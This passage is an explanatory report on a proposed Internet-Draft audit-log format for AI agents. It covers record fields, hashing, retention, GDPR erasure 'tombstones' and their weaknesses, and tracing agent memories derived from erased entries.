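*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents that covers most of these issues. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but the IETF hasn't approved it, and the IETF's page for the earlier version lists it as an individual document with no publication stream. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting on agent audit records, lists other proposals, so a different format may become the standard.

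Each record has 12 mandatory fields. They identify the record, session, agent and software version, give the time, action and outcome, and link the record to the previous one. Another field shows whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. A denial must be recorded in advance, since Sharif argues that one logged only afterwards doesn't prove that the system enforced it. A high-risk system must also record every payment before it happens. Optional fields hold the reasons for a denial and a timestamp from an outside service.

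To protect privacy, the records contain hashes of inputs, outputs and tool arguments instead of the text. Anyone who needs the text for debugging must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. This keeps the audit trail separate from the agent's memory, because an agent can't learn anything from a hash. An auditor also can't check a £500 limit against a hashed amount unless the shop keeps the original text or fills in the optional cost field.

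The draft recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. The 12-month period is twice the legal minimum, to allow for audits and investigations. The six-month period for other systems has no basis in the AI Act's logging articles. Under the GDPR, an organisation would still have to explain why it needs to keep records for either period. The draft is not a reliable guide to the law, because it also gives the superseded start date of August 2026 and wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

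When someone has a right to erasure, the draft replaces the record with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the record's identifier, time and place in the chain, and adds the reason for deletion and the original record's hash. The next record still contains that hash, so a checker can accept the gap. This works, but it has several weaknesses:

- Every tombstone gets the outcome "success", even if the original was "denied". An auditor who counted denials would miss the £900 refund.
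- Anyone who can edit the log could replace an awkward record with a tombstone and cite the GDPR. A copy of the session's final hash held outside the shop wouldn't expose this, because the tombstone preserves the hashes it depends on.
- If the original record had a signature, the tombstone keeps it, but the signature no longer matches the new content. The draft doesn't tell checkers to make an exception.
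- The draft recommends keeping a hash of the full original content, which it claims "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". It doesn't require a random value, so someone could guess short content.

The shop could fix the first two problems by keeping the original outcome and rule, and by having someone outside the refund team check each tombstone against the customer's request before approving it. The draft separately recommends an append-only copy of the log, run by someone other than the agent's operator, which would be a sensible place for that check.

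### Lessons from erased entries

Erasing a log entry doesn't erase what an agent has already learned from it. The draft has no record type for writing or reading a memory, so an organization that followed it exactly might not be able to find the memories that came from a particular log entry.

The law is clearest about memories that identify a customer and memories that aren't about any person. If a memory names the customer, or anyone could reasonably identify them from it, it is personal data and a valid erasure request covers it. "Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval" isn't about any person, so the shop can keep it even after erasing the data of every customer whose refund contributed to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, reasoned similarly in December 2024 when it said that the GDPR doesn't apply to the use of an AI model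 if that use involves no personal data, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully.

Many lessons are neither clearly identifying nor clearly anonymous. "Managers make exceptions for customers who were in hospital" names nobody, but if the shop has made only one such exception, a clerk might well know who it was. A lesson can also be harmless to privacy but rest entirely on the case of the person whose data was erased.

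To find which lessons depend on an entry being erased, the shop can build the memory with and without that entry and compare the results. A lesson that appears in both versions has other support, but if it disappears without the entry, it depended on that person, and the shop should delete it or check carefully that it identifies nobody. Systems such as Nakajima's ActiveGraph, which can rebuild an agent's state from its log, make this easier. The comparison is only approximate when a language model writes the lessons, because it may produce different ones each time from the same entries. The shop could repeat the process a few times and look for lessons that consistently disappear. It should also check any later lessons based on the ones that disappear.

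Erasing the November entry would leave an auditor unable to check "£450 works", just as if the log had expired. Before erasing it, the shop could record that a small refund had gone through under a particular version of the rule, without identifying the customer or giving the order number. That record would keep some of the evidence and probably contain no personal data.
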